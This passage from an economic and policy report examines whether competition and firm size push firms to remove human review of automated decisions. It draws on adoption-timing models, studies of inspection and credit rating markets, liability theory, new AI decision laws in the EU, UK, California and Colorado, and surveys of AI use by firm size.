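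The fear of being second has this effect only if going first pays well. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain is small enough, both firms can settle on a late date. If the leader in the example earned $1.5 million instead of $1.8 million, both firms could keep review for about 12.6 years, and neither would gain by removing it sooner. Both would be better off than in the race.

Uncertainty can also lead competing firms to wait. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model in which nobody knows whether a new technology will be profitable until one firm tries it and the others see the result. Firms race to be first if success is likely, but if it is doubtful, each prefers that the other take the risk, and a firm with a rival may even wait longer than a monopolist would. The model seems to fit the removal of human review well when nobody yet knows how many errors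 will surface or how customers will react. Competition might then delay the first removal but speed up later ones if the first goes well.

These models assume identical firms, so they cannot show whether large firms go first. Hoppe's survey covers some evidence on size, all of it from physical equipment. Rose and Joskow found that smaller electric utilities were slower to adopt new technologies. Karshenas and Stoneman found that firm size affected the adoption of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, but found little sign that firms were responding to their place in the order of adoption. The best evidence of a race comes from Genesove's study of how American daily newspapers replaced their printing presses in the 1960s. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press.

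One finding in the survey goes against the size claim. A firm that is better at gathering information learns faster, but it may also demand stronger evidence before it adopts. Weiss found that makers of printed circuit boards with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt a new process early. Large firms can audit thousands of automated decisions in days, and some may use that ability to hold out for better software.

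### Losses that fall on the whole industry

Competition can also lead firms to automate more than is good for them as a group. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which reduces sales across the industry. A firm that automates a job keeps all the wage savings but bears only part of the lost sales, because its former workers also bought from its rivals.

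Here N stands for the number of firms, not the number of decisions. Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the industry's resulting loss of sales, and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. With N identical firms, each bears ℓ/N of the loss from its own automation and automates a share of tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k.

The firms' combined profit would be highest if they automated a share (s − ℓ) ÷ k. The share they choose is higher by ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k, so over-automation grows with the number of firms, N.

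In the paper's main illustration, AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost pay. As fractions of the wage, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. If k is 1, a monopolist automates 35% of tasks, which is also the best share for the industry as a whole. The share is 52.5% with two firms and 66.5% with ten, and it approaches 70% as the number of firms grows. Every firm would earn more if all of them automated less, but each gains by automating more regardless of what the others do, so a voluntary agreement would not last. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem.

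The model is about jobs, not review, and all its firms are the same size in the baseline. It also depends on workers buying a good deal from their own industry, but a bank that dismisses its loan reviewers will hardly notice losing them as customers. The more useful idea is that a firm in a crowded market ignores most of the damage it does to the industry.

The following calculation extends the model and is not a result from the paper. If firms differ in size and the cost of automating a given share of tasks is proportional to size, a firm bears a fraction of the lost sales equal to its market share. With the same figures, a firm with 40% of the market would automate 56% of its tasks and a firm with 5% would automate about 68%. The large firm automates less because it bears more of the lost sales.

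The same reasoning applies to review if errors make customers distrust the whole industry. Suppose the firm with 2 million decisions has 40% of a market and the firm with 50,000 has 1%, and that every uncaught error costs the industry another $500 in lost business, shared in proportion to market share. Review catches an error in 1.2% of decisions, so it saves the large firm another $2.40 per decision. This is more than the $2.20 the firm would otherwise gain by removing review, so it keeps its reviewers. Review saves the small firm only another $0.06 per decision, and the firm removes it as soon as it can buy the vendor's tool. If the large firm were split into four rivals with 10% each, review would save each of them only another $0.60 per decision, and they would gain by removing it.

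In this case the size claim is false and the competition claim is true. But the result depends on the shared loss per error. If it were $300 instead of $500, the large firm would remove human review.

### Vehicle inspections and credit ratings

Some of the most direct evidence on whether competition makes checks less strict comes from businesses that sell checks. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state sets the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, and many drivers just want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year, so a garage that fails cars risks losing repair business.

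In a study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, each extra rival led to a pass for roughly one in eighty of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

This effect is small, but several comparisons suggest that competition caused it. At stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by city governments and utilities, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages. They also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. The effect was strongest for models from 2000 and earlier, because looser rules for those cars made it easier for a mechanic to hide a fault, and it was close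 to zero for newer models.

New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points at garages less than a year old and by 0.07 points at the rest. If new firms tend to be small, this counts against the claim that competition pushes large firms to remove human review first, but Bennett and colleagues compared garages by age, not by size.

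The effect was much larger in Chile, where about half of the local inspection markets have only one firm. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The government decides how many firms may operate in each market, and in 13 markets it invited bids to add one or more. The paper compares pass rates for the same cars and the same firms before and after a rival entered.

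A new rival raised the chance of a car passing the whole inspection at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose about 5 points from 90%, so firms rejected only half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates started to rise at least two quarters before the rival opened, probably because firms wanted a reputation for leniency by the time drivers had a choice. Inspections also became 26% shorter, which could mean better service or less careful work.

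The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing firms, they found almost no effect. Studies of markets that already have several competitors can therefore miss most of competition's effect. A test of whether competition leads firms to remove human review would be more informative in places where a firm faced its first serious rival.

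In both countries the inspectors stayed, but their checks drifted towards nominal review.

The credit rating industry is a test case with large incumbents. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated corporate bond ratings, which the companies issuing the bonds pay for. Their competitor Fitch increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly.

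As Fitch's share rose, the two incumbents gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a low share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a high share. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that an agency pays for careful rating now to protect its future profits, and a good reputation is worth less if a rival is going to take some of those profits.

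Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn checked for this by predicting Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone, and by showing that accounting figures had not become worse at predicting default. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. This result casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it does not overturn the separate finding about default.

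The evidence from vehicle inspections is stronger, especially in Chile, where the date of entry is known and the same cars appear before and after it. Applying it to automated decisions requires some care, because drivers want a lenient check and the exhaust affects other people. A borrower who expects approval may likewise prefer a quick answer to a careful one, but a borrower whom the software has wrongly refused wants a careful answer.

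### Human review as a selling point

Competition can also give firms a reason to keep human review, if customers care about it. Becker and Milbourn cite other researchers' findings that competition improved assessments in two markets. One is share analysis, where the investors who use the forecasts indirectly pay for them and soon find out whether they were right. The other is the rating of insurance companies, where a second agency's entry improved the ratings. Competition seems most likely to weaken a check when the paying customer gains from leniency and mistakes take years to appear.

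This can be added to the break-even rule. Let h be the share of customers who leave because no person checks their case. Removing review now saves

c + m(v − h) − qdL

per decision. With v still at 1% and h at 2%, the saving is $1.20 and the break-even volume rises to about 417,000. If h is above 3.2%, no volume justifies removal. A monopolist's customers cannot leave for either reason, so its break-even volume stays at 227,000. Competition therefore delays removal wherever more customers would leave for lack of a person than for lack of speed.

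But a firm can keep such customers without reviewing every case. If 2% of customers want human review and the firm reviews only their cases, it spends an average of $0.08 per decision to avoid losing $2. Firms will probably offer review on request and automate the other decisions.

A small firm may be better able than a large one to make human review its main selling point. If its volume is below the break-even point for automation, it will keep its reviewers anyway, so advertising them costs little. A large rival would have to give up the savings from automation to offer review to every customer. Competition could then widen the gap, as large firms remove review to work faster and small firms keep it to set themselves apart. This is the most plausible way for competition to make large firms remove review before small ones, although part of the effect comes from small firms keeping review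 longer.

Some evidence suggests that competition improves service that customers can see. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more goods in stock, although research on factories and other retailers found the reverse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), the OECD expects AI to help smaller firms compete on quality and user experience instead of scale alone. This argument concerns what firms can offer by using AI, so it only weakly supports the idea that customers will choose a firm because it employs people.

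Customers can tell whether a person answers the phone, but not whether anyone read their file before the bank refused them. A firm that advertises human review can save money by giving reviewers less time per case, and it will lose few customers as long as they cannot tell the difference. Competition for customers who want a person may therefore preserve the visible parts of human service better than the review itself.

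## Liability, reputation and law for large and small firms

Customers may not know whether anyone read their file, but they can still sue over a decision that harms them. The break-even rule has so far been based on the assumption that a firm bears the full loss from each error. A firm with little money may not, which can lead a small firm to remove review before a large one does.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

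Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave an early formal account. A firm is judgment proof if it cannot pay the damages that a court awards against it. In Shavell's model, a firm can spend x on care, which lowers the chance p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises x + p(x)H. But a firm whose assets, y, are smaller than H can lose only y, so if it is neutral towards risk it minimises

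x + p(x)y.

Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, a firm with very few assets takes no care. Above that level, firms with more assets take more care.

To apply this to human review, take two firms that each make 50,000 decisions a year and could use the vendor's tool from the earlier example. Removing review would save each firm $65,000 a year. One firm is worth $1 million and the other $1 billion, including the future profits their owners would lose in bankruptcy. Suppose removing review creates a 1% chance each year of a $10 million harm to outsiders.

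| | Firm worth $1 million | Firm worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose from the harm | $1 million | $10 million |
| Average loss per year | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly gain from removing review | +$55,000 | −$35,000 |

The poorer firm removes review and the richer one keeps it, although the danger to outsiders is the same. Any firm worth less than $6.5 million would remove review.

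A firm worth $1 billion would usually make more decisions, so it would also save more by removing review. If the chance of harm grows with volume, a firm with 2 million decisions would average 0.4 such harms a year, at an expected cost of $4 million. That is slightly more than the $3.9 million it would save, so it would keep its reviewers, and the size claim is false with these figures. But if each harm cost $9 million instead of $10 million, the expected cost would fall to $3.6 million and the large firm would remove review too.

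The legal rule also matters. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose review cuts the chance of the $10 million harm from 1% to 0.2% instead of eliminating it. Under strict liability, a firm that keeps review still pays for the remaining accidents, so review is worthwhile only for firms worth more than about $8.1 million. Under negligence, a firm that keeps review pays nothing for them, and the threshold falls to $6.5 million. Shavell proves more generally that firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. This depends on whether courts can recognise proper care. If a court accepts a signature as proof of review, a firm can escape liability with only nominal review.

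Insurance could make up for the missing assets, but a poor firm has little reason to buy it. Nine-tenths of the premium on a $10 million policy would cover losses that the firm worth $1 million would never have to pay. If the government made insurance compulsory, an insurer that charged $100,000 a year more to firms without review would give even this firm a reason to keep its reviewers. But the insurer would have to know whether the reviewers were reading files carefully, and Shavell points out that insurers can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device but find it harder to monitor behaviour. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also notes that compulsory insurance may keep firms with few assets out of the market.

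The judgment-proof problem arises only when the harm is more than the firm is worth. Almost any lender can pay for a $150 error, so the problem should matter little for ordinary consumer loans. It should matter much more where one bad decision, or one fault repeated thousands of times, can do great damage.

### Future sales at stake

A firm that removes review also risks its reputation. In Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's classic 1981 account, customers pay a trusted firm somewhat more than its costs and stop buying if it cheats on quality. Suppose a firm saves $2.20 per decision for one year by removing review, after which customers find out and it permanently loses the extra profit it earned from their trust. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra profit of $0.11 per decision each year is worth $2.20 today, so a firm with a larger extra profit than that should keep review. The firm's volume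 of decisions makes no difference, because the savings and the loss both grow in proportion to it.

Size matters if one visible error puts off customers everywhere. Suppose that one automatic decision in a million causes a scandal that a reviewer would have prevented, and that each scandal costs the firm 2% of its annual profit margin. If each decision earns a margin of $100, a firm making 2 million decisions a year has a margin of $200 million. Its two expected scandals a year would cost $8 million, so it keeps review. A firm making 50,000 decisions a year can expect one scandal every twenty years, at an average cost of $5,000 a year, so it removes review. The large firm's expected loss is 1,600 times as big because it has forty times as many chances of a scandal and forty times as much to lose from each.

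With these figures, firms that make between about 12,000 and 838,000 decisions a year gain by removing review. Smaller firms cannot cover the fixed cost, and larger ones risk too much damage to their reputation. The first firms to remove review could therefore be mid-sized.

If customers judge a firm by the number of scandals they hear about, large firms have more reason for caution than small ones. The effect of size mostly disappears if customers allow for the number of decisions a firm makes, since two scandals in 2 million decisions are then no worse than one in a million. Newspapers probably push customers towards counting scandals, because an error at a famous bank is more newsworthy than the same error at a small one.

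Competition can weaken this restraint by reducing the profits that a good reputation protects, as Becker and Milbourn argued for credit ratings. If competition cut the margin in the example from $100 to $40, the large firm's expected loss from scandals would fall to $3.2 million, less than the $3.9 million it would save by removing review, so it would remove it. The combined claim is true in this case because reputation had held back only the large firm, and the small firm had already removed review.

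### Firms that never employed a reviewer

Large, established firms may also be slower to change. Their compliance staff can object, a union can bargain over the reviewers' jobs, and older computer systems may need rebuilding before software can act without a person. Suppose an established firm with 50,000 decisions must spend $200,000 on severance and on connecting the vendor's tool to its systems. If it saves $65,000 a year, it would need about three years to recover the cost. A start-up of the same size can use the tool from its first day, and would have to spend money to add reviewers. This difference comes from the firms' age, although new firms are usually small.

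A survey that counts removals of human review would also miss start-ups that never had it, which might lead researchers to conclude wrongly that large firms went first. They can avoid this error by recording each firm's share of automatic decisions from the day it opens.

Still, a firm built around automation may choose to keep human review for some decisions. International Business Times' *California Employers Will no Longer be Able to Fire People Just Using AI* (2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that managed a San Francisco shop in an experiment by the start-up Andon Labs. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to Andon Labs, a person reviewed and approved the decision before it took effect.

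Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a business with no human editor, in which software collects news stories from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. He expects oversight to erode in established companies as well. In his example, a company that prepares tax returns uses software that updates its own advice when the tax code changes, and the directors must decide whether human specialists should double-check the updates. Fagan argues that once the software is better than the specialists, the directors can probably meet their legal duties by making sure it stays better, which might involve little more than keeping it up to date.

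This argument rests on capability more than on competition. Competition encourages entrepreneurs to build machines that outperform people, and the better machines then make oversight redundant. This fits the break-even rule, in which a lower error rate reduces the value of review. But the calculator is a poor comparison for lending or hiring, because anyone can check a sum, while a bank that refuses a good borrower never finds out that she would have repaid. Directors may therefore find it hard to know when the software has become better than their staff.

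Fagan suggests that companies could spin off the parts of their business that run on fixed rules into separate entities, though he does not compare large and small firms. An entity with few assets would be judgment proof. A large firm could then remove review there and put much less of its own money at risk, so its wealth would no longer be a reason for caution.

### What the law requires

Several general laws limit how much human review firms can remove. Sector rules, such as the US market access rule for brokers and the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, add other duties.

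| Law | Applies from | Size threshold | Would nominal review satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | May 2018 | None | No |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | February 2026 | None | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | December 2027 or August 2028 | None | No, but nobody has to check every case |
| Privacy rules on automated decisions (California) | January 2027 | About $28 million in revenue, or either of two data tests | No |
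| SB 947 (California) | July 2027 | Covers employers across the state | Not if software is the main factor |
| SB 26-189 and its rules (Colorado) | January 2027 | None | Generally no |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bars firms from making significant decisions about people solely by machine unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person consents. A lender that relies on the contract exception must still let the applicant ask for a person to step in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would let firms use this exception even where a person could have made the decision.

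The UK relaxed its similar rule in February 2026. Firms may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people and let them contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The old rule encouraged nominal review, so some of the review that firms drop may have been worth little. Because the law changed on the same day for firms of every size, the UK would be a good place to test whether large firms remove review first.

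Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that firms use for hiring and credit scoring. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them, and the firms that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Exception review could satisfy these requirements. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

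California's privacy rules are the clearest example of a law that exempts small firms. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a business is exempt if its revenue is below about $28 million, it handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and it earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The rules on automated decisions apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A larger firm that removes this kind of review must, with some exceptions, let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person, while an exempt small firm has no such duty. The rules therefore count against the claim that large firms will remove human review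 first.

California's governor signed SB 947 in September 2026. International Business Times reports that the law will bar employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If software is the main factor, they will need other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation. A signature alone would not be enough, although a manager could still write an evaluation to match the software's score.

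Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any "person doing business in Colorado", regardless of size, that uses the technology for decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The law-firm blog Byte Back (2026) points out that, unlike California's rules, the law's definitions do not depend on what role a person plays. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for human review, which the firm must provide as far as this is "commercially reasonable", but the firm may still make the initial decision automatically.

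The detailed rules, which the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, are stricter about nominal review. Staney (2026) explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that if a recruiter saw a candidate's AI score, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. An employer can rebut this by showing that the recruiter independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has overruled the software also helps. When a rejected candidate asks for human review, the firm must complete it within 45 days without help from AI. The law therefore requires a person even if the software becomes the better judge, as Fagan expects. A court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

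The standard for a review on request may still be low when little is at stake. In one example from the draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published in August, software refuses a shopper a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the minimum, but does not have to examine the underlying evidence. Such a check would catch a software fault, but it would not help the applicant on parental leave, whose score was low because the system worked as designed.

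### Fines and the cost of compliance

A common argument is that the same law burdens small firms more because large firms can absorb fines and spread the cost of compliance. The point about compliance costs is stronger. AFSA (2026), a trade group for US consumer lenders, told Colorado that firms would need qualified reviewers, training, access to evidence and a system of records. Much of this cost is fixed. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked the state to let firms handle requests and reviews centrally instead of product by product, which would mainly help firms that sell many products.

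Suppose a firm that removes pre-decision review must spend $150,000 a year on compliance. The firm with 2 million decisions still gains $3.75 million a year from removal. The firm with 50,000 decisions would lose $85,000, so it keeps its reviewers. With the vendor's tool, the break-even volume rises from about 11,800 decisions to 100,000. A law meant to protect human review can therefore preserve it mostly at small firms and restore the gap between large and small firms that vendors had nearly closed.

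Vendors could close the gap again by handling compliance for their customers. If twenty firms shared the $150,000, the firm with 50,000 decisions would gain $57,500 a year from removing review. The Colorado Department of Law asked in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) whether the rules should require vendors to help with customers' requests. The cost of compliance is unclear, and the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of it (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The Chamber, AFSA and SIFMA all represent businesses that would have to pay, so they have a reason to stress the burden.

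Regulators can also require less of small firms. Colorado's August draft listed the firm's "size and capacity" among seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, and placed the burden of proof on the firm. A small firm that removed human review before decisions might also be able to refuse some requests for review afterwards.

The argument about fines is weaker, because a firm that can afford a fine still has reason to avoid it. Colorado's penalties are up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If one decision in 500 broke the law, the firm with 2 million decisions could face fines of $80 million, about twenty times what it saves each year by removing review. If it is worth $1 billion, it can pay and would lose the full amount. The firm with 50,000 decisions could face fines of $2 million,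 but if it is worth only $1 million, it can lose no more than $1 million. By Shavell's reasoning, a fine is a stronger deterrent when the firm is able to pay it.

Large firms can treat a fine as a business expense when the law caps the total. If the cap were $1 million a year for every firm, the firm with 2 million decisions would remove review, pay the fine and still gain $2.9 million. The GDPR avoids this by capping fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

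The chance of a penalty matters as much as its size. Until 2030, Colorado must give firms 60 days to correct a violation before it takes action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw also quotes the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A small firm that attracts few complaints might reasonably expect a warning at worst, and so decide not to employ reviewers or pay for compliance. A large bank has thousands of refused applicants who might complain, so it could not count on escaping notice.

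## Survey evidence on AI use and staff replacement by firm size

Liability, reputation and law can each delay the removal of human review, sometimes at large firms and sometimes at small ones, so theory alone does not show which will remove it first. The broadest data come from surveys of thousands of firms. These provide only indirect evidence on whether large firms go first, because most measure whether firms use AI or have replaced staff with it, not whether a person still checks each decision. One German survey provides a little evidence on whether competition pushes firms to remove human review. None of the surveys tests whether competition pushes large firms to do so before small ones.

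### AI use by firm size

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees and 32% of firms with 100 to 249 reported using AI in spring 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

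Use has since risen further. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with 5 to 19 employees. Willison gives no margins of error for these small differences, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also describes a J-shaped pattern in the Census data. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, finds more AI use at the smallest firms than their size would predict. Age may partly explain this, since young firms are active users of AI and tend to be small.

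Comparisons over time need care because the Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. It then asked about use in any business function, and about 30% said yes by February 2026. Much of that jump must come from the wording. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses could not say whether they used it, up from 10% or 11% in late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

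A large firm is also more likely to report AI use simply because it has more employees. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of using AI in a way that the person answering the survey would report. A firm with 5 employees would then report AI use about 5% of the time and a firm with 300 about 95% of the time, even though their staff use AI equally often. The actual gap between large and small firms is much narrower, so it does not show that large firms rely on AI more heavily.

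The survey evidence also doesn't show that large firms have removed more human review. The most common uses of AI are in sales and marketing (52% of AI-using firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and much of this work doesn't involve deciding individual cases. Large firms could adopt AI before small firms do but wait longer to let it make decisions.

### Replacing tasks and jobs

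Survey questions about what AI has replaced are more relevant here. The Census Bureau included a set of them in its survey from November 2025 to February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those it asked. Bonney and colleagues used the answers to study whether firms use AI, which business functions use it, and which tasks workers use it for.

Among firms using AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 66% used it only to augment tasks, meaning it helped employees with their work without taking over any of it or creating new tasks. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports from the same survey that 44% of AI users said it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10% said it did a task that an employee used to do, and 11% said it did something nobody had done before. The 66% and the 44% are hard to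 reconcile unless the 66% is a share of only those users that reported some effect on tasks.

About 18% of firms used AI, and 10% of those had replaced a task with it, or about 1.8% of all firms. Of the firms that had replaced a task, 7.1% said AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier. Extensive replacement has therefore become more common among these firms, but it is still rare overall, at about one US employer in 800.

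These answers could overstate or understate how much human review firms have removed. A firm whose software now prepares credit reports has replaced a task, but an officer may still make every decision. Conversely, a firm whose managers approve whatever the software recommends would probably say that AI supplements their work. The UK employers who spoke to the ICO similarly saw their hiring software as decision support. Some of the 66% may therefore have only nominal review.

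An earlier round of the same questions allows a rough comparison by firm size. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed answers from December 2023 to February 2024. When they counted every AI-using firm equally, 26.6% had used AI to do workers' tasks. When they weighted firms by number of staff, which gives large firms most of the weight, the figure was 14.9%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that large users of AI were less likely than small ones to have used it for workers' tasks.

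But many respondents at large firms answered "don't know", which made up 8.1% of answers when firms counted equally and 37.0% when they were weighted by staff. Without those answers, the shares are 29% and 24%, a difference that sampling error could easily explain. Someone filling in the form for a company with 5,000 employees may not know how its claims department uses AI. The survey is therefore least reliable for large firms, which matter most to the claim about size.

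The results for jobs do not support the size claim either. In the earlier round, 2.6% of AI-using firms said AI had reduced their employment, but they employed only 1.2% of the staff at AI-using firms, so they were mostly small. Tabarrok reports that in the newer round the effects on employment were similar across firm sizes. Other surveys also find little change so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

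One result is consistent with the economic argument that large firms will remove human review first. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job decreases if they used AI in more business functions or invested more in reorganising their operations around it. After controlling for both factors, they found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI and job decreases. This would fit a high fixed cost of replacing people, since saving wages requires redesigning a department, which costs much more than giving staff a chatbot. Large firms can spread that cost over more decisions. However, the link is a correlation, and firms that were already cutting staff might have adopted AI more widely for that reason.

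Job losses are a poor measure of how much human review firms have removed. A bank can stop having staff review loans and move them to other work, or let its loan volume double without hiring more reviewers. In both cases, employment stays the same while the share of loans decided without human review rises.

### Managers' views on human oversight

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers directly how much human oversight mattered to them. Their experiment was part of a survey of 1,435 German firms with at least five employees. The firms were in manufacturing or the information economy, which covers IT, media and professional services such as tax advice.

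Each manager imagined that the firm needed extra capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. Rost and Stephany randomly assigned about half of the managers to read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries, and the rest to read about tasks that called for judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone and how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically.

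Managers rated the importance of human review at 4.32 on average even for standardised tasks, and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones. Complexity had a larger effect on their willingness to use AI instead of hiring, which averaged 3.21 for standardised tasks and was 0.54 points lower for complex ones. Managers at firms that used more kinds of AI rated review as slightly more important, so experience with AI does not seem to have made them value review less.

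Rost and Stephany tested whether making a task more complex changed the answers more at large or small firms, and found no significant difference. This result doesn't show whether large and small firms value review equally, because large firms could rate it lower for both simple and complex tasks and still show the same effect of complexity.

The high scores are also weaker evidence of actual review than they look. The managers answered about a hypothetical case in which review cost them nothing, while the break-even rule depends on whether review is worth its cost. The question did not specify how many results a person should check, so a manager who has staff audit one case in a hundred could still answer 5.

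Large firms differed more from smaller ones in their managers' expectations about hiring. In both industries, firms with at least 100 employees were the most likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years. In the information economy, 43% of these large firms expected to hire fewer entry-level staff. If these expectations prove correct, large firms will have fewer people available to review decisions, but it is unclear whether they intend to cut review work.

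In the survey, 41.9% of firms whose revenue had fallen and that expected another fall thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither falling nor growing steadily. The difference remained after Rost and Stephany adjusted for industry and size. Firms under financial strain may therefore be keener to replace people. But falling revenue is a crude measure of competitive pressure, since in a recession a firm can lose sales without losing customers to a rival.

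### Automated decisions in UK finance

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance, found that 55% of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to the technology news site DIGIT. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, and only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

The regulators published their latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 86%, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The new survey also covers AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial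 Times*, reports that 80% of the firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents carry out trades within a year.

In finance, then, using AI is far more common than letting it act on its own. According to the same article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. These firms are among the largest in finance and could all afford the safeguards, so fixed costs are unlikely to be the reason.

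One of the 2% figures is a share of uses and the other is a share of firms, so they do not show that autonomy stayed the same between 2024 and 2026. A share of uses can also be very different from a share of decisions. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 50 uses of AI. One screens 10 million card payments a year with no human review, and each of the other 49 helps staff with 2,000 cases. Only 2% of the bank's uses are fully autonomous, but 99% of its decisions are automatic. A large bank is more likely than a small one to have a use with such high volume, so counting uses could hide the difference that the size claim predicts.

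Splitting the results by size would not help much, because the samples are small. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2024) counts 118 respondents in the 2024 survey, which the regulators grouped by sector. About 100 firms completed the whole of the 2026 survey. AI use also varied widely by sector in 2024, from 95% of insurers to 57% of firms that run financial market infrastructure, such as clearing houses. Dividing each of six sectors into three size groups would leave an average of about six firms per group.

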